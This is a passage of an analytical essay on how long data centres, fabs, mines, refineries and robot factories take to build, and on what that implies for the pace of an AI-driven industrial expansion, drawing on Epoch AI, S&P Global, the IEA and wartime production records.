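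Ordinary projects tend to run late. Atif Ansar, who led the 2014 dam study, co-founded Foresight Works, which sells scheduling software to data centre builders. In the Fierce Network article he says that nine out of ten data centres finish late, with an average delay of 34 percent. At that rate, a project planned for 24 months takes about 32. The figures come from private data that outsiders can't check, and Ansar's company profits from concern about delays. But 34 percent is close to the average overrun for fossil fuel plants, so it is not surprising.

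Ansar blames overruns on poor estimates more than on waits for power or equipment, because builders know how long those waits are and could plan for them. That may explain the overruns, but planning for a six-year wait for power doesn't shorten it.

Owners have a strong reason to hurry, because a three-month delay can wipe out a data centre's expected lifetime profit, according to Ansar. Most of these delays are therefore unlike the pause at TSMC's second Arizona fab, where the company was content to leave a building empty until demand improved.

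Announcements are an especially unreliable guide to how much capacity will open. Fierce Network reported that Synergy Research Group knew of 497 data centre projects in the global pipeline in 2025, but such projects can still be delayed or cancelled. A company may also announce a total for a campus that it plans to open one building at a time. Epoch AI gives two examples, both larger than a gigawatt. The developer Crusoe aimed to bring its site at Abilene, Texas, to 1.2 gigawatts in 2026, two years after construction began. Meta expected to finish its Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, after four or five years. Some buildings can start operating long before the full site is ready, so a fair count of delivered capacity includes only those with both chips and power.

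Some plans never get funded. In early 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, sought to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, and Epoch AI says investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Community opposition can also delay projects. Greig and colleagues list it, along with a shortage of transmission lines, among the factors already holding back wind and solar farms, and a data centre that relies on a new wind farm is delayed too.

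### A year for every tenfold increase

In the same analysis, Epoch AI tries to combine these waits into a rule, estimating that each tenfold increase in the computing power an AI company owns adds about a year to lead times. "Lead time" here means the whole period from planning a project until the resulting AI model is in use, not just the wait for an order.

| What the company has to do | Investment in computing | Lead time |
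|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Greatly upgrade a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Lead time rises by four to five years as spending grows from $30 million to $300 billion, or roughly one year for each tenfold increase. It rises in steps because each row marks the point where a company has used up some existing stock. A small company can rent chips that are already running. A larger one has to buy new chips, and for an even larger one, no available building can hold them. Spending $300 billion could require tens or hundreds of millions of chips. TSMC made one to two million of Nvidia's H100s in 2024, so upgrading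 present fabs might no longer be enough.

Several entries are judgements at the optimistic end of the evidence. Large American power plants have taken two to six years to build, but Epoch AI uses two to three because it expects strong demand to remove some of the usual obstacles. The four to five years given for a new fab is close to typical, counting from planning to full-volume production.

Epoch AI then applies the rule to OpenAI, which had more than $15 billion worth of computing power in 2025 and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. If that growth continued, the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times push the date to about 2035.

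Those five years are more than the rule alone would suggest. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or 1.8 tenfold increases, which would lengthen lead times by only about two years. Epoch AI's estimate is higher because it expects investors to pay for one expansion, wait to see what it earns, and only then pay for the next, so the added wait recurs at each stage.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that investors would wait. A company that was sure of its returns could order the next data centre, and the fab to supply it, before the last one opened. Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely because a mistake would be so expensive, and it is sceptical of the GATE economic model, in which the best choice is to invest $25 trillion in AI at once. But it accepts that investors might commit sooner if they had better benchmarks or better ways to predict what a more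 powerful model will earn. AI that could do all human cognitive work would probably resolve many of their doubts. The physical waits in the table would remain, but companies could go through several at the same time.

Epoch AI says developers can also save time by applying for permits before they have funding, and a government could spend heavily to speed up construction, as the United States did to build the atomic bomb. Robots might build faster and AI might improve the designs, though Epoch AI calls these possibilities "very speculative". It accepts that each tenfold increase might add only four months to lead times, but it still expects them to grow enough to slow the expansion of computing power.

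The rule also predicts poorly far beyond the table's last row. Lead times rise down the table because each larger purchase reaches further back in the supply chain, from chips to buildings to fabs. Once companies are building fabs all the time, buying ten times more adds another year only if the next stage back, such as ASML's factories or the mines that supply copper for the power lines, takes even longer to expand.

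## How long mines and refineries take

New mines have taken about 16 years on average to go from discovery to production, nearly twice as long as a large dam takes to build. In a panel discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *Geopolitics of Materials*, Jonathan Price, who runs the mining company Teck, said that a new mine takes 10 to 20 years, compared with one to three for a data centre. A buildout could not be fast if it had to wait that long for metal, but it can get a lot of metal without opening new mines, and construction takes up only a small part of the 16 years.

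### From discovery to production

The 16-year average comes from the data company S&P Global. *From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026) covers 232 mines and projects on deposits discovered since 1990. The 203 operating mines took 14 years on average, and the 29 that have not opened are expected to take an average of nearly 30. Individual mines in an earlier sample of 127 took from six to 32 years (Manalo, 2023). The IEA's figure for copper is about 17 years, according to *Acid test* (2026), an article on the agency's latest minerals outlook.

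National averages depend heavily on which projects the researchers include. The three American mines in the 127-mine study took an average of 13 years. *Mine development times* (Bonakdarpour, Hoffman and Rajan, 2024) added ten American projects that had not opened, which raised the average to almost 29 years. One of the ten is a Nevada lithium deposit found in 1978, long before electric cars created a large market for lithium. The US mining industry's trade association supported the 2024 study, although S&P says the association supplied no data.

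Mines seem to be taking longer to open. Those that opened in 2005–09 took 12.7 years on average, and those that opened in 2020–23 took 17.9 (Manalo 2024). S&P's comparisons with the 1990s, when the average was about six years, probably overstate the increase. The 2026 study covers only deposits found since 1990, so it leaves out the slower mines of that decade. A mine in the study that opened in 1999, for example, can't have taken more than nine years from discovery.

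For the 127 mines, Bonakdarpour and colleagues divide the time into stages.

| Mines | Discovery, exploration and studies (years) | Wait for a construction decision (years) | Construction to start-up (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold (70) | 11.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 15.2 |
| Copper (34) | 12.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 16.2 |
| Nickel (13) | 11.0 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 17.5 |
| All 127 | 11.9 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 15.7 |

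Construction takes only about a seventh of the total time. Before building, companies drill to find out how much metal a deposit holds, study whether a mine would be profitable, and apply for permits. Then they wait for finance and the remaining permits. The Celestial nickel mine in the Philippines took 12 years to go from the end of its studies to production, as its ownership changed and its owners struggled to raise money.

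A forecaster should leave out the first stage if miners have already found and studied enough deposits. According to S&P Global (2025), the copper industry is now concentrating on older, undeveloped discoveries. Copper mines took 3.8 years to open after the studies ended, and nickel mines took 6.5. Some of the undeveloped deposits will take much longer. The Resolution copper deposit in Arizona, discovered in 1995, lies a kilometre deep at a site that Native American tribes consider sacred, and a mine there may not open until the mid-2030s.

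### Delays and unexpected ore

McKinsey's *The capex crystal ball* examined 80 mining projects and found that, after adjusting for outside influences, they took about 25 percent longer than planned and cost about 40 percent more. McKinsey puts the average overruns for projects above $1 billion at 52 percent for time and 79 percent for cost. Copper projects were especially unpredictable. A third of them ran more than 30 percent late, compared with 13 percent of iron projects.

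Mining Journal's *Chile study sees 26% mine development cost overruns* also reports delays, averaging eight months across 194 projects from 1994 to 2014. Mining Weekly's *More than two-thirds of megaprojects face cost overruns* describes an EY study in which half the projects were late even after their owners had tried to catch up. The construction times in the table already include such delays.

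McKinsey attributes about two-thirds of the overruns to poor initial estimates and the rest to poor execution. Mining has the additional problem that nobody can inspect most of the ore before digging it up. Engineers design the processing plant from samples. If the rest of the ore is harder or contains different minerals, the plant may recover less metal than planned until they modify it. McKinsey found technical problems, a category that includes badly defined ore bodies, in 46 percent of cases. It also criticises companies that skip tests of how their ore will behave in the plant.

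*Delays bog projects*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reports on a World Bank study by Charles River Associates that gives examples of what delays a start-up, such as an uncharted underground stream that floods a shaft, a poorly designed furnace, and variations in the ore. Remote mines may also need their own roads and power lines. Manalo (2025), in *From 6 years to 18 years*, mentions limited infrastructure in eastern Russia, where three mines raised the country's average.

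Mines can also lose output after they open. A mudflow at Grasberg in Indonesia in September 2025 cut that year's output to about half the 2024 level, and *Acid test* reports that the mine won't fully recover until 2028. Accidents and other disruptions reduced the world's mined copper output by more than 6 percent in 2025.

### Metal without new mines

The quickest large source of extra metal is often an existing mine, which already has roads, power and a processing plant. A speaker on the Suits and Boots podcast estimates that expanding existing mines, or finishing those under development, usually takes two to five years. However, the capital cost per tonne of copper capacity added by expansion has risen 65 percent since 2020, to about the level of a new mine.

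Stockpiles would not last long. According to the US Geological Survey's summary *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026), American producers, users and metal exchanges held 450,000 tonnes of refined copper at the end of 2025. That was nearly four times as much as a year earlier, but less than three months of American consumption.

Recycling is a limited source of additional copper. Scrap provides about 30 percent of American copper supply, but most of it is factory waste, which only returns metal that the factories had recently bought. Old products yield 160,000 tonnes a year, about 7 percent of consumption. In principle they could yield far more, because nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use. Recovering 1 percent of it each year would provide 8 million tonnes, about a third of what mines produce, but much of the copper in use is in buildings and machines that people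 still need.

Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's longer analysis of growth in an automated economy, notes that an aluminium conductor needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current but weighs half as much. Motors and transformers wound with aluminium are about 30 percent larger. Ore supply is not a constraint, but smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity, so replacing copper adds to the demand for power.

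Finally, buyers can outbid other users for existing supply. According to The Deep Dive's *IEA Warns Copper Supply to Face 30% Deficit by 2035*, AI data centres could use 250,000 to 550,000 tonnes of copper a year by 2030, at most about 2 percent of world demand. AI companies could take that much from other industries without any new mine, but doubling the world's power and machinery is a far larger task.

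### Copper for one doubling

The world mined about 23 million tonnes of copper in 2025 and refined 29 million, with scrap supplying most of the difference. In the United States, 23 percent of copper goes into electrical and electronic products and 7 percent into industrial machinery. If the same shares apply to the 800 million tonnes in use worldwide, power equipment and machinery contain about 240 million tonnes. This rough estimate excludes the wiring in factory buildings.

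Binder expects electricity generation to double in four years. Doubling all that equipment in the same time would take 60 million tonnes of copper a year, twice what the world's refineries produce. But there are several ways to reduce the need for new copper.

| Step | Copper still needed over four years |
|---|---|
| Double all power equipment and machinery | 240 million tonnes |
| Get a third more output from existing and new equipment, so that the stock has to grow by only half | 120 million tonnes |
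| Use aluminium in place of half the copper | 60 million tonnes |
| Divert half the world's refined copper for four years | 2 million tonnes |

On these assumptions, output could double with almost no new mines, but the assumptions are demanding. American utilities already run at about 73 percent of capacity, so raising their output by a third would bring them close to their limit. If repairing and replacing existing equipment still used as much copper as it does now, the diversion would take about 70 percent of the copper that now goes into buildings, vehicles and consumer goods.

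A single country could double its equipment more easily than the whole world could. A country with a tenth of the world's equipment would need 24 million tonnes, or 6 million a year for four years. The yearly amount is about a fifth of present refined output, and a rich country could outbid others for it, even without the other savings.

The second doubling of electricity is much harder. The stock of equipment would by then be 1.5 times its original size and already running near its limit. Doubling that stock, with aluminium replacing half the copper, would take 180 million tonnes of copper. Binder expects the second doubling to take two years, so refineries would have to supply 90 million tonnes a year, about three times what they produce today. New mines on deposits that companies have already studied could open in time if work began at once and the construction decision and building took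 the usual 3.8 years. But before the first doubling was complete, miners would have to start enough of these mines to multiply the industry's size.

If aluminium replaced nine-tenths of the copper instead, the second doubling would need only 18 million tonnes of copper a year, but also 81 million tonnes of aluminium. Smelting that much aluminium would take about 140 gigawatts of continuous power. Smelters and power plants, rather than copper mines, would then limit the buildout.

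### Binder's ore-depletion calculation

Rapid growth would also force miners to use poorer ore. Binder argues that this would barely slow an automated economy. The calculation uses American industrial statistics to estimate how fast such an economy could grow if it reinvested all its output. With plants running around the clock apart from necessary downtime, the economy would grow at a rate of 0.788 a year, doubling about every ten and a half months.

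Copper ore has fallen from about 2 percent copper in 1900 to about 0.5 percent today. When the grade halves, a mine has to dig and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of metal, so it needs roughly twice the equipment:

capital per tonne, relative to today = 0.5 ÷ new grade in percent

Doubling everything the world has built would take another 800 million tonnes of copper. The poorest ore in use would then contain about 0.37 percent copper, and the capital needed would be 1.4 times today's. For an economy five times today's size, the grade would fall to 0.25 percent and the capital needed would be twice today's. For one ten times today's size, the grade would fall to 0.15 percent and the capital needed would be 3.3 times today's. The formula probably fails soon after that, because below about 0.1 percent the copper atoms are scattered through ordinary rock, and extracting them could take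 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

Binder then makes mining more expensive in the growth calculation. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed twice as much capital, the growth rate would fall from 0.788 to 0.786 a year. In practice, those mines might need two to three times as much capital over the first several doublings, and mines for iron and other ores about 1.5 times as much. These increases together would lower the growth rate by about 0.02 a year and add just over a week to the doubling time. The effect is small because, as Binder points out, mining is only about 1 percent of output. Oil is a much more serious constraint, and avoiding it would require a costly switch to electricity.

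This argument is about cost, but an economy that can afford poor ore still has to wait for the mines to open. Waiting can partly be treated as another cost. In an economy that doubles every year, money tied up for the 2.4 years it takes to build a copper mine could have grown about fivefold elsewhere. If the owner paid for everything on the first day, the delay would be equivalent to making the mine five times as expensive. A fivefold rise in capital for copper, nickel, lead and zinc together lowers Binder's growth rate only to 0.780. An economy that was already growing quickly could therefore afford slow mines if it started enough of them in advance.

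The cost argument doesn't apply to the first few years, before the extra mines open. Paying more can divert copper from other buyers, but it can't produce copper this year from a mine that opens in four years. A shortage can stop production even when the missing material is a small part of the product's cost. Rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, account for less than 1 percent of a car's value, and the IEA calculates that tripling their price would raise the cost of a car by 0.1 percent. Yet when China restricted exports of some of them in April 2025, some carmakers had to slow or stop production.

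Lead times could become a problem again once known deposits run short. Flanagan cites an estimate that identified deposits held 1.5 billion tonnes of unmined copper in 2015 and that undiscovered ones held another 3.5 billion. Doubling the capital stock twice, with no switch to aluminium, would take 2.4 billion tonnes, so miners would have to find and study new deposits for the second doubling, which has taken about 12 years in the past.

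Binder's calculation is good evidence that ore depletion won't set a low ceiling on long-run growth, but it is much weaker evidence about how soon the first doubling could happen.

### Refining and rare earths

Amoah, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Hidden Mineral Crisis*, expect power equipment and mineral processing to limit data centres more than the materials in AI chips do. Copper smelting is a partial exception, because it has spare capacity. The IEA reports that smelters run at around 85 percent of capacity in China, which has about half the world's capacity, and below 70 percent elsewhere. Raising them all to 90 percent would increase output by roughly a sixth without any construction, if mines could supply enough ore.

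Most of this spare capacity exists because China built smelters quickly. China has accounted for over 90 percent of the world's growth in copper smelting since 2005, and its share of capacity has risen from around 15 percent to 50 percent. For minerals in general, a refining project costs 20 percent to more than 150 percent more to build outside the country that dominates the industry, usually China. A buildout in China could draw on experienced builders and nearby equipment makers, while one in the United States would have to buy refined metal from China or spend years developing the same skills.

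Refineries can also run short of chemicals. More than 15 percent of newly mined copper comes from ore that companies treat with sulphuric acid. *Acid test* reports that some producers had only 30 to 60 days of sulphur or acid left after the Strait of Hormuz effectively closed in February 2026, cutting off much of the world's sulphur trade. New copper mines that use this process would also need more acid plants.

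Rare earths are harder to replace than copper, and the robot loop needs them because compact, powerful motors generally use rare-earth magnets. Ferrite magnets don't need rare earths, but they store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy in the same volume. New mines outside China wouldn't be enough, because by 2035 existing and planned refineries outside China could process only about two-thirds of the rare earths mined there, and the planned magnet factories could use only about a third.

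The IEA estimates that building alternative supply chains for magnet rare earths would cost about $60 billion over ten years, less than Micron plans to spend at Clay. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that new American projects and higher output in Malaysia have slightly reduced the concentration of rare-earth refining. But only one company outside China supplies the equipment for an important step in making high-performance magnets, and its machines reportedly cost more than ten times as much as Chinese ones and take longer to arrive. An AI company could easily afford them, but it would still have to wait for delivery, as chipmakers do for ASML's machines.

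## Robot factories and the fastest builds on record

Denain and Rivière estimate that a company in China with enough money and orders could probably build a robot factory in six to nine months. Their study for Epoch AI examines how fast people could expand robot production if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. The buildings are therefore a smaller obstacle than fabs or mines. Making enough parts and bringing a new production line to full output are likely to take longer than building the factory.

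### What the world makes now

Denain and Rivière estimate output in 2025 for five kinds of robot.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Humanoid output has grown fastest, but it started from a few hundred robots, and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. If the trend continued, the world would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031, though Denain and Rivière consider that figure very speculative. The trend for four-legged robots is more reliable because companies buy them for work such as inspection and security.

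### Building or converting a factory

The estimate of six to nine months relies heavily on Tesla's Shanghai car plant, which made its first trial cars eight months after groundbreaking. Chinese factories more often take 10 to 12 months. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more.

Western companies can save time by converting a car plant, which takes 6 to 10 months. Ford, for example, converted a three-million-square-foot plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. Conversion offers little advantage in China, where a new factory can be ready just as quickly.

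To work out how many factories a boom would need, Denain and Rivière start with RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory owned by the American company Agility Robotics. It makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year and has a target of 10,000. They assume that it will reach 60 percent of the target:

6,000 robots ÷ 70,000 square feet = about 0.09 robots per square foot per year

Car plants make about 0.1 cars per square foot a year. If humanoid plants made 0.09 robots per square foot, producing 10 million a year would take about 110 million square feet, or around 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would take about 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. Neither number is large, since a single fab takes 6,000 construction workers.

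The calculation applies to factories that have finished ramping up production. Even at 500 robots a year, RoboFab makes only 0.007 robots per square foot, about a twelfth of the assumed figure. The similarity to car plants makes the assumed figure believable for an experienced manufacturer, but not for a factory in its first year.

### The shortage of reducers

Denain and Rivière divide the world's yearly output of each component by the number in a typical humanoid. This gives the number of humanoids the world could make in a year if no other industry used that component. Reducers, the gear units in a robot's joints, give the lowest limit.

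| Type of reducer | World output a year | Needed per humanoid | Humanoids possible a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary, for joints such as the thigh | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal, common in elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave, for wrists and other tight spaces | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

The limit of 500,000 is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025, so reducers would constrain a boom more than they constrain robot makers today. If the reducer shortage eased, other parts would limit production. The world's supply of torque sensors would be enough for 1.25 million humanoids a year, and its supply of servo motors for about 4.5 million.

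Reducer makers can expand much more easily than chipmakers because they work to tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres and don't need cleanrooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and at least quadruple by 2030, and think a sudden rise in demand could increase it 10 to 30 times.

More dexterous hands would make the shortage worse. The calculation assumes a fairly simple humanoid, but each hand of Tesla's Optimus robot has roughly 50 actuators to move the fingers. If most manufacturers copied that design, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers, and many would be smaller than the ones suppliers now make. However, many warehouse jobs don't require such dexterity, and better software has sometimes let robots do precise work with simple grippers.

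### Robots by the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière suppose that at the end of 2027, robots become capable enough to create huge demand. Companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, which leaves about two years of full-speed production before the end of 2030. Denain and Rivière think 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by then, and 5 to 10 million is plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and the factories open on time. More than 15 million would require unusual luck and probably simpler robots.

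Robots could help build factories and make parts, but only after the first few waves of production had put many of them to work. Denain and Rivière assume that people run everything, so their estimates are probably too low for a world where AI manages the expansion. But they are generous in assuming that money stops being a constraint as soon as the robots are good enough.

The benefits of scale are one reason to expect plenty of demand. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* assumes that each doubling of production cuts costs by 20 percent, as happened with solar power. Raising output a thousandfold, from 10,000 humanoids a year to 10 million, takes ten doublings. The cost of a $100,000 robot would then fall to

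$100,000 × 0.8^10 = about $10,700

which is roughly what it costs to make a car.

In *AI 2027*, superintelligence also arrives at the end of 2027, and a year later robot production reaches a million a month, or 12 million a year, which makes the scenario easy to compare with these estimates. Denain and Rivière expect humanoid production to be about 200,000 a year when demand takes off, so reaching 12 million humanoids would require 60-fold growth in a year. Output would have to grow only about ninefold if the scenario's total also counted robotic arms and four-legged robots, and the world already makes more than a million robots a month if vacuum cleaners are included.

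### Company targets and actual deliveries

Makers of humanoid robots have often delivered far fewer than they announced. Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would make 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025, according to techyes' *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings*. The consultancy Omdia, cited in Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025*, estimates that Tesla shipped between 150 and 500.

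A factory's stated capacity can also far exceed its output. Humanoid Intel's *Figure AI's BotQ Is Now Building One Humanoid Per Hour* reports that Figure AI's production line can make 12,000 robots a year, but at the time the company had delivered just over 350 of its latest model. At one robot an hour, even a line that never stopped would make only 8,760 a year. The Chinese company Leju and a partner opened a factory that completes a robot every 30 minutes, according to Supercar Blondie's *China's new factory is producing one humanoid robot every 30 minutes*. But Counterpoint Research (2026) counted only 650 Leju humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026.

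Still, industry-wide shipments are growing quickly. Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Over 16,000 shipped in the third quarter alone, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), a Taiwanese report on Counterpoint's figures. That is about 64,000 a year. If that rate doubled every nine months, it would reach roughly 230,000 by the end of 2027, close to the 200,000 that Denain and Rivière assume.

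Shipment counts are uncertain. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites another research firm's estimate of 19,100 robots for the first half of the year and a Chinese industry group's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000. Few of these robots do industrial work. By Counterpoint's figures, 13 percent went to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehouses and logistics, together about 4,000 robots. More than 60 percent went to entertainment, research or collecting training data.

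Market forecasts that don't assume a leap in robot ability are much lower than Denain and Rivière's. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports a forecast of 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030.

Tesla stopped making its Model S and Model X cars at Fremont, California, in early May 2026 and began installing lines to build Optimus robots in their place. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) cites a report that output rose from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August. In October, Tesla announced that the Fremont line had made its first production-quality robots. The conversion took less than six months, faster than Denain and Rivière's usual range.

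Ramping up production will take longer. Tesla designed the line to make a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week, but Musk said in October that reaching this rate would take at least another year. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that the hands, durability and AI all still need work. Musk wants to be sure that a robot doesn't wear out after a month, and he doesn't expect to deliver any to other companies until around the end of 2027.

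*Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that Optimus has about 10,000 components and that Musk expects the slowest part of the supply chain to determine output. If Optimus used as many planetary reducers as the humanoid in Denain and Rivière's calculation, the Fremont line would need six million of them a year at full speed, twice what the world makes now. Developments Today's *Tesla shifts factory planning toward humanoid robots* reports that Tesla is also preparing a line in Texas for 10 million robots a year.

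Tesla's target of a million robots a year at Fremont also looks ambitious for the space. Tesla says the old lines could make 100,000 cars a year. Denain and Rivière expect robot and car factories of the same size to make similar numbers, which would suggest about 100,000 robots a year. Tesla may well beat that estimate because a humanoid is much smaller than a car, but no humanoid factory has yet come close to a million a year.

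These missed targets are only partly evidence of slow manufacturing. Few customers want thousands of robots that can't do much useful work, and Tesla is still changing the design. Better AI could remove both reasons for delay, but deploying the robots would still take time. In the debate with Cotra, Lee points out that Waymo has working self-driving technology and will still need years to make most taxis driverless.

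### Tesla's Shanghai plant

Tesla's Shanghai factory is the best-known example of a very fast build. It went from permits to a power connection in 168 working days, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time*. The magazine puts this at about six months, though 168 working days would take nearly eight months at five days a week. Neither figure measures the time to reach large-scale production.

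| Time since groundbreaking in January 2019 | Progress |
|---|---|
| Just over 7 months | Apparent pilot production |
| 9 to 10 months | Complete cars in trial production |
| About 12 months | First deliveries; more than 1,000 cars a week |
| About 33 months | 300,000th car expected |

Tesla started with a finished car design, experience from its first factory and suppliers already making the parts. Fortune's *How Elon Musk Built a Tesla Factory in China* (2020) reports that only about 30 percent of the plant's parts came from local suppliers when it opened. Tesla could build the factory quickly because much of the supply chain already existed elsewhere. A closed robot loop would have to build that supply chain too.

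The Chinese government also removed many obstacles. It had recently changed its rules to let a foreign company own a car plant outright, and state banks provided loans. InsideEVs' *Let's Take A Closer Look At Tesla's Incredible Progress In China* reports that officials approved one of the factory's certificates in three days. Even so, in October 2019 Tesla was making trial cars but was still waiting for the manufacturing licence it needed to increase production, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Shanghai* (2019).

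When deliveries to the public began in January 2020, the plant was making just over 1,000 cars a week, a third of what Tesla planned for its first phase. According to InsideEVs, the plant made its 300,000th car about 21 months after the first sales. That is an average of about 3,300 a week. Today the plant can make more than 950,000 cars a year. A forecast that assumed full output after 168 days would have been wrong by years.

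Tesla's second Shanghai plant, which makes large batteries, suggests that the first plant's construction speed was repeatable. It produced its first battery nine months after Tesla acquired the land, compared with 12 months for the car plant, according to the Shanghai government's *Tesla Shanghai Megafactory officially goes into operation* (2025). But production again took much longer to ramp up than the plant took to build. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reported that the plant was still increasing production, well over a year after it opened.

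### Wartime factories and Ukrainian drones

Wars have caused some of the fastest increases in production on record. Denain and Rivière compare annual growth in output before and after a sudden rise in demand. The doubling times are calculated from their figures.

| Product | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
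| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 | 16 months |

American aircraft and tank makers could draw on the factories, machine tools and trained workers of the country's huge car industry. The government stopped civilian car production in early 1942 and gave weapons makers priority for materials. Even so, Ford's Willow Run plant reached one bomber an hour only in 1944, three years after the government's request. More than half of that time was spent raising production after the plant completed its first bombers in the autumn of 1942.

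Synthetic rubber is a better guide to creating a new industry. Chemists already knew how to make it, the government paid for the plants, and companies agreed to share their patents. Building the industry from almost nothing still took four years. Aircraft and tanks are a reasonable precedent for forecasts that rely on converting car plants, but rubber deserves more weight in forecasts of new industries, such as mass production of tiny reducers for robot fingers.

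Ukrainian drone makers needed hardly any factories at first. They assembled drones in small workshops from motors, cameras and other parts already sold in large numbers, and the government removed import taxes on drone parts. Output rose to more than two million a year. That growth is hard to reconcile with the multiplier of 1.32 in the table, which may describe the much larger world market for drones. Either way, small drones are a poor model for humanoids, because many of them have to survive only one flight, while a factory robot has to work for months or years.

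To forecast robot production, Denain and Rivière calculate how far each emergency raised the yearly multiplier. For fighter planes, 2.8 ÷ 1.25 is 2.2, and for Soviet tanks, 1.91 ÷ 1.32 is 1.4. They apply this range to humanoids, assuming that output is doubling every nine months by the end of 2027, a yearly multiplier of 2.52. Three years later, yearly output would be between

200,000 × (2.52 × 1.4)^3 = about 9 million

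and

200,000 × (2.52 × 2.2)^3 = about 34 million

They round this to 10 to 30 million, well above the 5 to 10 million they consider plausible after looking at factories and reducers. The lower estimate is more convincing, because the top of the wartime range requires output to multiply by 5.5 every year, faster than anything in the table. That figure depends on an industry that is already growing very fast being able to speed up by the same factor as a slow-growing one.

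Even so, wartime production shows that output of a complicated product can double in less than a year, several times in a row. At that rate, robot makers could match Forethought's estimate that the number of robots might double in about a year. But the wartime industries grew by taking workers, materials and factories from the rest of the economy. According to official statistics, the whole American economy grew by less than 20 percent in each year of the war. Robot makers could also take resources from other industries for a few years, but the entire industrial base couldn't keep doubling this way.

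### Factories that automated too early

Some companies have tried to run factories with very few people, but the results were poor. In the 1980s, General Motors planned a "lights-out" factory in Saginaw, Michigan, with no workers. According to The Economist's *Manufacturing's 'ChatGPT moment' has arrived* (2026), the robots couldn't tell car models apart, fit bumpers or paint properly. Costs ran far over budget, and the company eventually closed the factory.

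Tesla repeated part of this mistake with its Model 3. It planned to make 5,000 cars a week by the end of 2017 but took until mid-2018 to reach that rate, and Musk admitted that the company had automated too much. Fortune reports that Tesla spent billions of dollars and came within weeks of running out of money. Tesla had the factory and its equipment throughout this period but lacked a production process that worked.

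Today's AI could easily tell two car models apart, so it would have avoided one of General Motors' problems. Other causes of slow production growth have less to do with intelligence. Lambert reports that Tesla has had trouble at Fremont with fragile robot hands, misaligned parts and suppliers that can't maintain quality at high volumes. Better engineers might solve these problems faster, but they would still have to make parts, run them until they broke and change the design.

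Gradual automation has a better record. A Siemens factory in Amberg, Germany, makes about 20 times as much as it did when it opened in 1989, with roughly the same number of workers, according to The Economist. That is growth of about 9 percent a year. The factory shows how far automation can raise output over decades, but not that it can do so in a year or two.

### How to read a record time

A record build proves that a speed is possible, at least under the conditions of that project. It is strong evidence against the claim that a large factory must take three years, but much weaker evidence about how long the next factory will take, because people notice the fastest project and forget the others.

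Suppose that a certain kind of factory takes 12 months to build on average, and that about one in six takes less than nine months. If build times follow a lognormal distribution, with a few very slow projects, the fastest of 100 would take a little under six months. That record wouldn't show that its builder had a better method, since 100 projects would normally include one that fast. If a robot loop needed ten of these factories, it would have to wait for the slowest, which would typically take about 19 months.

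Still, luck may not explain every record. Tesla's two Shanghai plants and China's usual build time of 10 to 12 months suggest that experienced Chinese builders can regularly work much faster than Western ones. AI managers might spread their methods widely, most plausibly where a project was fast because of good planning and quick approvals, which others could copy.

It is weakest where the project used something scarce, such as the empty factory that housed Colossus or the established suppliers behind Tesla's Shanghai plant. If hundreds of companies tried to buy reducers and hire the best construction crews at once, most would have to wait, as buyers of large gas turbines have had to.

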